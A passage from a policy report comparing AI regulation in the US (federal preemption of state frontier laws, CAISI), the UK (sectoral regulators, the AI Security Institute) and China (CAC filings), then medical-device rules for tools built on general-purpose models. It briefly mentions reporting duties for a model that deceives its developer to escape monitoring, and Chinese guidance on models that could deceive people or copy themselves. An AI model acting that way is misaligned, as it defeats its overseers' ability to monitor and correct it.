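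California, the industry's home state, has the longest deadline and the lowest maximum fine of the three state laws. This resembles banking, where state examiners were more lenient when local jobs were at risk. But three laws are too few to show that California was protecting its companies, because it also legislated first and later states often build on earlier laws.

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

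The broadest attempt at preemption came before any of the three laws existed. In 2025, supporters put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most rules that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Negotiators shortened it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) recounts. By September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on another bill that would override state AI laws.

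The moratorium offered almost nothing in place of the state laws it would have suspended. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that Congress has typically replaced state law with a federal rule. They add that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress cannot simply forbid states to legislate in a field, but has to create a federal scheme that regulates the private companies involved. The moratorium may therefore have been open to legal challenge.

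President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and threatened states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order does not itself cancel a state law, so the government still has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. IAPP describes the RAISE Act as the first major state AI law to pass despite the order, and Illinois followed with its own law seven months later.

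On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower plan, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill. It would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The article also reports a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

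Unlike the moratorium, the draft contains substantial federal rules, many taken from state laws. Large developers would publish safety frameworks and risk summaries, and frontier developers would report critical incidents to a federal agency within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. The draft improves on those laws by making some incidents reportable before anyone is harmed. But it drops the requirement to report cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. It also excludes frontier developers with revenue of $50 million or less, whom the states require to publish basic facts and report incidents.

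Its biggest addition is a federal system of licensed auditors. Large developers would have to hire one within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that, to check their compliance and judge whether their precautions were adequate. Illinois's audits would be yearly and focus on compliance. Under the federal bill, fines could reach $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to order a company to stop a violation.

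### Development and use

The draft would bar states from passing or enforcing a law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before deployment, including setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would keep laws that apply to everyone and their rules on what happens after deployment, such as how companies offer and use AI products.

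Many products don't divide so neatly. Suppose a state passes a law on chatbots for teenagers with three rules:

- The company must remind users every hour that they are talking to a machine.
- The chatbot must not encourage self-harm.
- Before release, the company must train the model not to express romantic feelings to minors.

The reminder rule would almost certainly survive because the company can comply by changing the chat window, but the romance rule almost certainly would not, because it tells the company how to train its model. The self-harm rule is harder to classify because it describes only how the product must behave. It looks like a rule on use if a filter on the chatbot's answers is enough to comply, but it in effect requires a change in development if filters miss too many dangerous answers and only further training works.

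Bullock thinks courts would look at this practical effect. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which concerned a California ban on selling meat from pigs that had been unable to walk. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Supreme Court held that the sales ban in effect did so, so federal law displaced it. By the same reasoning, a state could not get around the draft by telling a company which chatbots it may offer when the only way to comply is to retrain the model.

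But the federal meat law used different words, and Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute contains the phrase "specifically regulating". That phrase is narrower than "relating to", which would cover almost any law that mentions AI, and probably broader than "expressly regulates", which depends only on a law's wording. Judges would have to work out its meaning case by case. Under a test of practical effect, the answer might also change with the technology, because better filters could let a company comply after deployment with a law that once required retraining.

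Better wording of the boundary would not fix another problem with the draft. Its federal safety duties concern catastrophic risks from frontier models, but its ban on state laws covers the development of any AI model, for any purpose. If only training can stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, the draft would override a state rule against this without adding a federal one. A family might still be able to sue under general laws after a death, but no regulator would gain the power to demand a safer model beforehand.

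The gap could extend beyond the three frontier laws. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly also displace parts of a Texas law that forbids developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, California's AB 2013, and the law that replaced Colorado's broader rules on algorithmic bias. State laws on chatbots and child safety, such as Idaho's, might or might not survive.

### Voluntary reviews and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

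While Congress considers the draft, the federal government examines models mainly by agreement with developers. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which certain frontier developers share models with the government before public release so that it can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. According to Bullock, the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, leads the programme, which evaluates models' offensive cyber capabilities. Tests for hacking ability would probably not identify a model that gives bad medical advice.

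An intelligence agency can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of real attacks, which no state regulator could do. But secrecy also limits who can use the findings. If the agency learned of a weakness affecting products in hospitals or banks, it might be unable to share the details with the authorities that supervise those institutions.

The government can also use powers designed for other purposes. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands, to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock is unsure whether the decision was wise, but he criticises the process because officials seemed to have been caught by surprise and because they relied on powers of uncertain legal scope that gave the company no due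 process. The episode is his main evidence that the government will act against a model it considers dangerous even if Congress has set no procedure.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is the civilian body for this work. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department. CAISI evaluates national security risks from AI models, writes guidelines on the security of AI systems and assesses how US adversaries use AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins judged in September 2025 that the US government was still far behind Britain's AI Security Institute in technical capacity.

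The Great American AI Act would make CAISI more like a regulator. It would move CAISI out of the standards institute and authorise $100 million a year for it, though Congress would still have to approve the money each year. CAISI would license auditors, receive incident reports and order extra audits, for example after a serious incident. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the documents companies publish, which might force a company like xAI to disclose more.

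The draft would let CAISI penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or refusing to hand over records, but Bullock finds no clear power to make the developer fix the problems the auditor identified. CAISI would have more information than it has now, but a company could still leave a known danger in place. Schwab and colleagues found the same weakness abroad, in testing bodies that cannot act on their own results.

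### The case for and against the draft

Bullock considers the draft the best publicly proposed federal framework for frontier AI, but he thinks Congress should not pass it as written. He favors federal rules because a serious threat to national security from AI could emerge within ten years, possibly within two, and he thinks only the federal government has the staff and legal authority to manage it. Building a competent agency takes years, so he argues that the work should start before an emergency. He does not consider state rules a substitute, because a New York financial regulator would face practical and constitutional limits if it tried to supervise California's software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

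He objects to the draft because it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in the next three years. SB 53 and its successors were meant as foundations for stronger laws, and he expects states to pass these as the risks become harder to deny. State legislatures have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. If the draft passed unchanged, a framework written in 2026 might end up governing far more capable models. He would accept federal rules on transparency, incidents and audits if they displaced only the state rules on the same subjects.

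The weak point in this argument is the forecast. Three frontier laws in ten months suggest that states would keep passing them, but New York's retreat on fines shows that states also back down. The ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, but three years is a long time in AI, and a state that wanted to respond quickly to a new danger in training would have to wait for the federal government to act.

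The federal agency might also be unwilling to act. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run much of the system, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules in court, but they could not strengthen weak ones. Bullock thinks the legal powers would still be worth having for a later administration that wanted to use them.

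Fu and Phillips-Robins look at earlier technologies and find that Congress has usually overridden the states for one of three reasons: to prevent conflicting rules in a national industry, to stop one state from imposing its preferences on the rest, or to use federal expertise. The table gives four of their cases.

| Field | What led Congress to act | What happened to state power |
|---|---|---|
| Air travel, 1958 and 1978 | Fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft under separate flight rules | A single federal system for airspace; later, no state rules on airlines' rates, routes or services |
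| Car emissions, 1965–1967 | California's limits, and plans for others in New York and Pennsylvania | Federal standards, with a waiver available to California |
| Nutrition labels, 1990 | A growing number of state labelling bills | Tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change |
| Labels on genetically modified food, 2016 | Vermont's law, and the prospect of others | A much weaker federal standard |

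The car and nutrition cases are useful because they fall between leaving all regulation to the states and removing the states' role entirely. For AI, a waiver like the one for cars could let California keep stricter rules while other states followed the federal ones. The car industry accepted two standards but opposed having several. The nutrition model resembles the draft's provision for state attorneys general, although the draft's frontier rules may be weaker than the nutrition rules were.

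Another possibility is a federal minimum that leaves every state free to go further. It would protect people in the 47 states without a frontier law of this kind. Companies would object that a minimum does not give them uniform rules. That objection is weaker while the three state laws are so similar, but it would become stronger if states began to prescribe different training methods.

In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that state laws had not created the chaos of conflicting rules that had been feared, and that no single state was about to set the rules for everyone. They thought the case for federal action was strongest for model development, which is a national market with large economies of scale and requires scarce expertise. They suggested a division between development and deployment as a natural starting point. The June draft follows that advice, and the chatbot example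 shows how much courts would have to do to settle where the boundary lies.

Events since then have supported their main finding. Three states have passed frontier laws, but these share one template, and Colorado has replaced its demanding AI law with a lighter one. The case for preempting state laws to resolve conflicts therefore remains weak. The case for federal expertise has become stronger because models can now carry out cyberattacks, but Congress could build that expertise without displacing state laws on development, by funding CAISI, giving it access to models and letting it share its findings with state officials.

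The Carnegie cases show how Congress has divided power, but they do not show which division protected people best, and aviation and food differ from AI in many ways. The study also warns supporters of preemption that a single federal regulator can slow an industry, as critics say of the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A company that wants to escape three light state laws may end up facing stricter federal regulation.

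### From the summer bills to the new Congress

Other proposals followed the June draft. In July, Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive national framework for frontier AI. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. The power to block a model would fill the gap Bullock found in the June draft, under which an agency could learn of a danger but not order a remedy.

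Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published in October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also displace some state laws. After safety advocates criticised it as too weak, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and would be rewritten. Requiring a court hearing would protect companies against hasty or political bans, which is a reasonable concern given the Fable 5 episode. But the government may not be able to prove an imminent catastrophe in time if a model can do its damage within days of release.

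Both levels of government have acted without waiting for these bills. California sued OpenAI in November, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The midterm elections that month gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state rules to survive but sees room for a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any new law would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

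If Congress does not pass H.R. 9925 before its term ends, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. By then, the New York and Illinois laws will be in force alongside California's. In the history that Fu and Phillips-Robins describe, the best time for a federal compromise is after conflicting state laws have started to multiply but before states have become attached to them. The new Congress will have little conflict between the three state laws to settle.

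## The United Kingdom and China: two ways of using existing regulators

Britain has no law aimed at frontier developers. Its regulators for medicines, finance and online services deal with AI in their own fields, and a government institute tests the most capable models when companies agree to share them. China also leaves much to existing ministries, but a company there has to satisfy a central regulator before it opens a chatbot to the public. Both countries have authorities responsible for AI in hospitals and banks, but only China gives an authority a general chance to stop a service before launch.

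### Five principles and many regulators

A government white paper of March 2023 set out the British approach, in which regulators would apply five principles in their own fields. *Governance of AI* (2024), by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, describes the principles, which cover safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest a decision and obtain redress. They are not law and give regulators no new powers, but regulators can use them to decide how to apply the powers they already have.

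The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) therefore asks whether clinical evidence shows that the triage tool ranks patients safely, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asks whether the bank's assistant treats customers fairly. Each agency knows its subject well, and neither has to learn a new rulebook. But no regulator's remit covers the weakness that both products inherited from the same model. In *Between Innovation and Oversight*, a comparison of AI rules in the EU, the US, Britain and China, Al-Maamari (2025) credits the British arrangement with agility but expects uneven coverage because the regulators coordinate little.

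The main link between these regulators is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the competition, data protection and communications regulators founded in 2020 and the FCA joined in 2021. Members use it to plan joint work and compare how they interpret the law, and in 2024 they opened a pilot service that answered companies' questions about products regulated by more than one of them. The forum has no powers of its own and cannot settle disputes between its members. The MHRA is not a member, so if the FCA found a fault in the bank's assistant, the MHRA would not learn of it through the forum unless someone decided to pass it on.

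Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was more critical in September 2026. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and finds that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates their work. The committee also objects that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations often have less money and are worse placed to find a fault, as the hospital would be with its triage tool.

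### Whether the regulators can do it

In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee still thought the sectoral approach was right, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, but it wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators turned out to lack powers. The committee was more worried about funding. The government had offered regulators £10 million to prepare for AI, which *Governance of AI* called clearly insufficient.

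A House of Lords inquiry into large language models also found legal weaknesses. According to *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, the peers wanted investigatory and sanctioning powers for some regulators, shared guidelines across sectors and faster funding for the government teams that support regulators. Without investigatory powers, a regulator has to rely on what a company chooses to tell it, however many specialists the regulator hires.

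These findings come from parliamentary inquiries, which rely mostly on testimony. The human rights committee took more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral sessions with academics, companies, campaigners, regulators and the minister. Testimony is better evidence of gaps in the law than of how often regulators miss a dangerous product, because nobody has had two regulators assess the same AI systems and compared the results, as the American bank examinations did with banks. The evidence that British regulators lack powers over models is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do poor work on the products they can regulate.

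### A testing institute without legal powers

The government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to supply the expertise that individual regulators lack. It now has over a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). That is more than twice the size of the EU unit that enforces the rules on models. The latest Budget set aside another £500 million for projects including frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

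Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri also think the institute's way of working is under threat, because it depends on early access to models, which companies grant out of goodwill. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, had already reported in 2024 that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite an agreement at the international AI summit that Britain hosted in November 2023.

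*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, describes what can go wrong when oversight depends on companies' goodwill. A company may withhold a new model from AISI, keep quiet about an incident, or release a model after AISI has reached a different view of its safety. In the last case the danger remains even though AISI has done its job properly. The committee states that AISI "is not a regulator" and wants a government that answers to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable.

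Narayan opened his October speech with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Earlier laws had failed to protect children in the mills because the state could not enforce them, and he concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. The comparison also works against his government's position, because the inspectors could enter mills and impose fines, whereas AISI has experts but no power of entry.

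### Who could order a change to a model

Suppose AISI finds that an unreleased model helps someone planning an attack on a hospital's computers. The developer disagrees about the danger and intends to release the model next week. Several British authorities have powers related to AI, but none of those powers clearly covers this case.

| Authority | What it can do | Why this does not settle the case |
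|---|---|---|
| AISI | Test a model that a company shares, and advise on repairs | It cannot demand access or changes |
| MHRA | Keep an unsafe medical device off the market | Its power covers the device, and the developer may sell none |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Order a company to change or stop its use of personal data | The danger does not come from personal data |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Enforce safety duties on online services | The duties concern users of a service and illegal content, and only some chatbots are covered |
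| Police and prosecutors | Pursue crimes committed with the model | They normally act after someone has planned or committed a crime |

The ICO has come closest to acting against a chatbot built on a general-purpose model. In 2023 Snap, the company behind Snapchat, gave its British users My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. That October the ICO issued a preliminary notice that Snap might not have properly assessed the risks to users' privacy, especially children's. A final notice could have made Snap withdraw the chatbot in Britain until it had done so. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in 2024 without an order. The ICO changed how Snap behaved, but it acted after the launch, on privacy grounds, and against Snap rather than OpenAI.

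Parliament has added two powers that apply more directly to AI models. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new offence covering AI models that someone has optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. Rules about what a model is built to do are unusual in British law, but this one covers only models adapted for one criminal purpose. It would not apply to a general model with a dangerous ability that its developer never wanted.

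The second power lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act by regulation to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or assist the most serious categories of online offence, according to the law firm Wiggin. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* notes that the power could bring many more chatbots under the Act, which carries penalties of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Ministers had not used the power by mid-October 2026, according to the House of Commons Library's *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). Regulations made under it might require safeguards against helping hackers, because hacking is a crime. They would do little about a triage model that ranks patients wrongly, because bad medical judgement is not illegal content.

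Narayan has suggested that copyright law already partly regulates frontier AI. He told an audience at Labour's conference in autumn 2026 that it is currently illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. He had also argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was overstating the legal position. Training on copied works without a licence may infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owner. A developer that buys licences or uses its own material may train a model of any size.

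Copyright is also a poor instrument for safety because the people who enforce it have no reason to care whether a model is dangerous, and because British copyright law does not cover training abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the training of its image generator, then dropped that part of the case after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain. Companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, so most training falls outside this kind of claim.

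British law can reach foreign developers to some extent. The Online Safety Act already applies to foreign services with many British users, and Parliament could make safety testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, much as the EU does. Models are harder to regulate when their developers publish the weights. The business committee points out that Chinese companies increasingly do this, and that such models are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. A British order could stop a hospital supplier from using such a model, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

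### The call for an AI bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the few companies building the most powerful models, and it made a similar commitment in the first King's Speech after its victory. More than two years later, the government had not introduced such a law. In its report of 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. Rijo counts 20 recommendations in the report, including due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers, and a ban on systems that infer people's emotions (*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, said a single regulator should set policy, monitor performance and have the power to enforce its decisions (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

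Sobel was also behind a separate bill to ban superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of the two houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. That reply did not settle the committee's proposals, to which the government had two months to respond. In the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), campaigners and academics complain that the 14 November deadline passed without a response.

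Narayan said at the party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and in his speech at Imperial College on 12 October that the government would legislate "wherever necessary". On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham asked companies to be open about risks, offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation and promised to seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. He announced no AI bill, but he promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services and data centres report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. These organisations would have to report such an attack if it was carried out with an AI model, but the developer would not have to report that its model had shown the ability to attack.

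The human rights committee is concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, and it puts a new regulator at the centre. The business committee lists ten gaps in the oversight of models, including access, independent checks, incident reports and the power to halt deployment, and thinks filling them will take several kinds of law. A bill could give AISI the right to examine models without creating a regulator for every use of AI, or it could create that regulator but leave it dependent on companies' own tests. The first bill would matter more for the model that helps hackers, provided that someone could act on AISI's findings, and the second would probably matter more for a biased recruitment tool.

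One argument for keeping AISI's testing voluntary is that companies may share more with a body that cannot fine them. Another is that staff who must write evidence for court have less time for research. These are reasons to give enforcement to another authority and require AISI to pass on serious findings. They are weaker reasons for having no enforcement, because companies with something to hide are the most likely to refuse a voluntary test.

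### How common the British route is

Most countries without a frontier developer have done something similar. Schwab and colleagues found that incident reporting usually runs through channels another regime had already set up, so the duty to report falls on whoever that regime covers, such as a bank, a platform or a public purchaser. Only 22% of the provisions in their survey are in binding law. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the survey's four subjects: systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Prohibitions target uses of a system almost four times as often as its capabilities, and a regulator enforcing a ban on a use has to wait until somebody misuses the system.

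These figures depend on the survey's counting method. The survey used searches of official texts made in June and July 2026. It included an instrument if the text defined general-purpose AI, or a recognised type of it, as what it governed, or if it contained provisions responding to risks specific to such AI. Loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction always counted as such risks. Each section of an instrument normally made one record, so a short paragraph of guidance counts as much as a section of a statute. An outside expert reviewed the results for each jurisdiction, and the survey recorded a subject as absent only after a completed search.

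Two of the survey's rules make reliance on existing regulators look rarer than it is. A law written in general terms counts only if its own text names a harm specific to general-purpose AI and extends its duties to AI output. The survey would leave out a medical device law that covers the triage tool because it is a device, without mentioning AI models. It would also leave out court rulings that apply old law to new systems. The survey is therefore better evidence of how little governments have written about AI models than of how much their existing laws can do.

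### China's filing system

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's central regulator for online services, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023 with six other bodies, responsible for economic planning, education, science, industry, policing and broadcasting. The measures took effect that August. Much as in Britain, each authority supervises generative AI within its own responsibilities under Article 16, and those in charge of particular industries may write rules for them.

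Article 17 adds the central check. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice the authorities have treated most public chatbots this way. The filing has several steps:

1. The provider tests its own model and training data against a list of risks.
2. It sends the results to the CAC's office in its province, with its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
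3. The provincial office reviews the file, tries out the service and passes the case to the national CAC.
4. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list, and the provider must display the filing details to users.

A company that builds a product on a model already on the list usually completes a simpler registration with the local office. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 filings, and local offices had registered 105 further applications.

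A technical document from February 2024 lists the 31 risks the assessment measures, in five groups: content that conflicts with China's core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The provider must draw at least 1,000 test questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

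This lets the CAC withhold acceptance until the provider retrains the model, a power no British authority has. After launch, Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, correct the fault through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. Officials can ask about the training data and the algorithm, and can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC have it blocked in China, but blocking does not oblige the company to change its model.

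The check is strict about speech and much less so about dangerous capabilities. Under the 2024 document, providers should watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these. A model could score well on all 31 risks and still be good at breaking into computer networks. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption covers a model that a company uses only internally, and probably a triage tool that only hospital staff use. Oversight of that tool would then depend on the medical regulator, as it does in Britain. Because the measures regulate services, it is also less clear how far they cover a developer that only publishes its model's weights for others to download.

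The changes of 2025 and 2026 have built on this system. Since September 2025, providers and platforms have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, under rules the CAC issued with the industry, police and broadcasting authorities. Since November 2025, a national standard has set basic security requirements for generative AI services. It covers most of the same topics as the earlier technical document. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 with its first article on AI. The article commits the state to better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but puts no specific new duty on model developers.

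In a comparison based on policy documents and case studies, Al-Maamari judges that China's central direction lets it put rules into effect quickly and on a large scale, but reduces public transparency and outside scrutiny. The comparison does not measure whether filed services cause less harm. The CAC publishes the names of the services that passed, but not their test results or the services it rejected, so outsiders cannot tell how often the filing has kept a faulty model from the public.

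## Medicine, machinery and finance: sector rules for products built on general-purpose models

Britain and China leave a hospital triage tool mainly to a medical regulator, and so do the US and the EU if it counts as a medical device. Sector regulators know what goes wrong in hospitals, factories and banks, and most of them can act against a dangerous product. A product built on a general-purpose model is harder for them to regulate because another company owns the model and can change it after they have approved the product.

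### When software counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some health software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, even if it is not part of a physical machine. Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions. The exemption depends partly on whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, according to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter.

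A triage tool that applies a published scoring rule to a patient's age and symptoms might pass this test, because a nurse can redo the calculation. A tool built on a language model is less likely to pass. It can give reasons for each ranking, but they may not be what produced it, and a nurse with a full waiting room has little time to check them.

Similarly, under the EU's 2017 medical device regulation, software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act also relies on what the provider intends, and its definition of intended purpose in the Osborne Clarke text covers statements in instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documents.

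A company that sells a general chatbot can stay outside device law by making no medical claims for it, even if it knows that many people ask it about their symptoms. If a man describes his chest pain in the same words to a hospital's triage tool and to a public chatbot that runs on the same model, he may get the same advice from both, but a medical regulator would have examined only the hospital's tool.

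Commercial chatbots were still outside the FDA's remit in September 2026, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. In 2025, William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the agency's digital health advisory committee that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used a model for their mental health, and that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. That would close the gap, but if use alone made software a medical device, almost every general chatbot would qualify, and the FDA would have to review products that change every few months.

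### Approving a product that people can ask anything

A conventional AI medical device does one job, such as looking for signs of a stroke in brain scans. The manufacturer can run it on several hundred scans with known diagnoses and count how many strokes it misses. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

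Generative AI is harder to approve for a stated purpose because users can type anything and the same question can produce different answers. A tool can also start by giving general information and end up telling the patient what to do. Testers can only sample these conversations. If a tool gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 test questions, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. At a million conversations a year, that could still mean up to 1,000 dangerous answers. The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble what patients really ask.

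The FDA has no guidance specifically for generative AI devices. It published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026, but the web page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper does not change policy. In the paper, the FDA considers rating a function's risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A score for a patient's future risk of heart disease would rank low on independence, and an instruction to go to an emergency department would rank higher. Tools for patients may carry more risk than tools for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a bad answer. In triage, sending too many people to hospital is a safety problem, as is sending too few.

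The FDA also suggests assessing these tools somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. Benchmark tests would serve as exams, covering areas such as clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in a clinical setting, for example through "shadow deployment", in which the tool runs alongside real care without affecting it so that clinicians can compare its rankings with their own. The comparison with doctors is limited because an examiner can assume that a doctor who handles difficult cases well will manage easy ones, but a model can pass a hard exam and still fail on an ordinary complaint in a language it handles badly.

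The most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring would show how the tool performs with real patients, but it would reveal faults only after patients had been exposed to them, and a hospital may not realise that the tool had ranked a patient who died too low. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring because current standards are looser than she would like. She thinks vendors should ensure their products keep working well, but in her experience that doesn't always happen.

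Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive when one company controls the whole product, but less so when the maker is a small software firm that knows its own code well and very little about its supplier's model.

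Formal rules may be a long way off. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but important guidance came years later, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington also notes that the agency did not settle which generative AI functions are devices or how its risk ratings would fit the three existing device classes. The FDA did not address whether it already has the legal power to do what it describes. It received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

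Many companies avoid seeking FDA approval by selling administrative tools that don't need it. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive. The FDA has let a few generative AI products into a pilot scheme called TEMPO, which exempts them from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to offer cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone. The scheme will give the FDA evidence about how these products perform, but no experience of deciding whether to authorise one.

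### When the supplier changes the model

The FDA already lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future updates and how the manufacturer will test them. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again each time. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that the manufacturer must follow the plan exactly. Similarly, under the AI Act, a change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or purpose.

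These procedures assume that the manufacturer decides when the device changes. Suppose the medical software firm's plan allows it to retrain its own part of the triage tool once a year, provided the tool still catches 98% of urgent patients. The company that trained the underlying model then replaces it with a new version. The new version scores better on general tests but interprets vague descriptions of pain differently, and the tool now catches 95%. The firm's plan does not cover this change, and the firm may not know about it.

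The firm can protect itself by insisting in its contract on a fixed version of the model and advance notice of changes. It can also run the same test cases every day and investigate when the answers shift. Before it moves to a new version, it can run that version alongside the old one without acting on its answers. These measures work until the supplier retires the old version, after which the firm has to switch, find another supplier or withdraw the tool. A small firm may have little bargaining power over this because a few companies supply most models.

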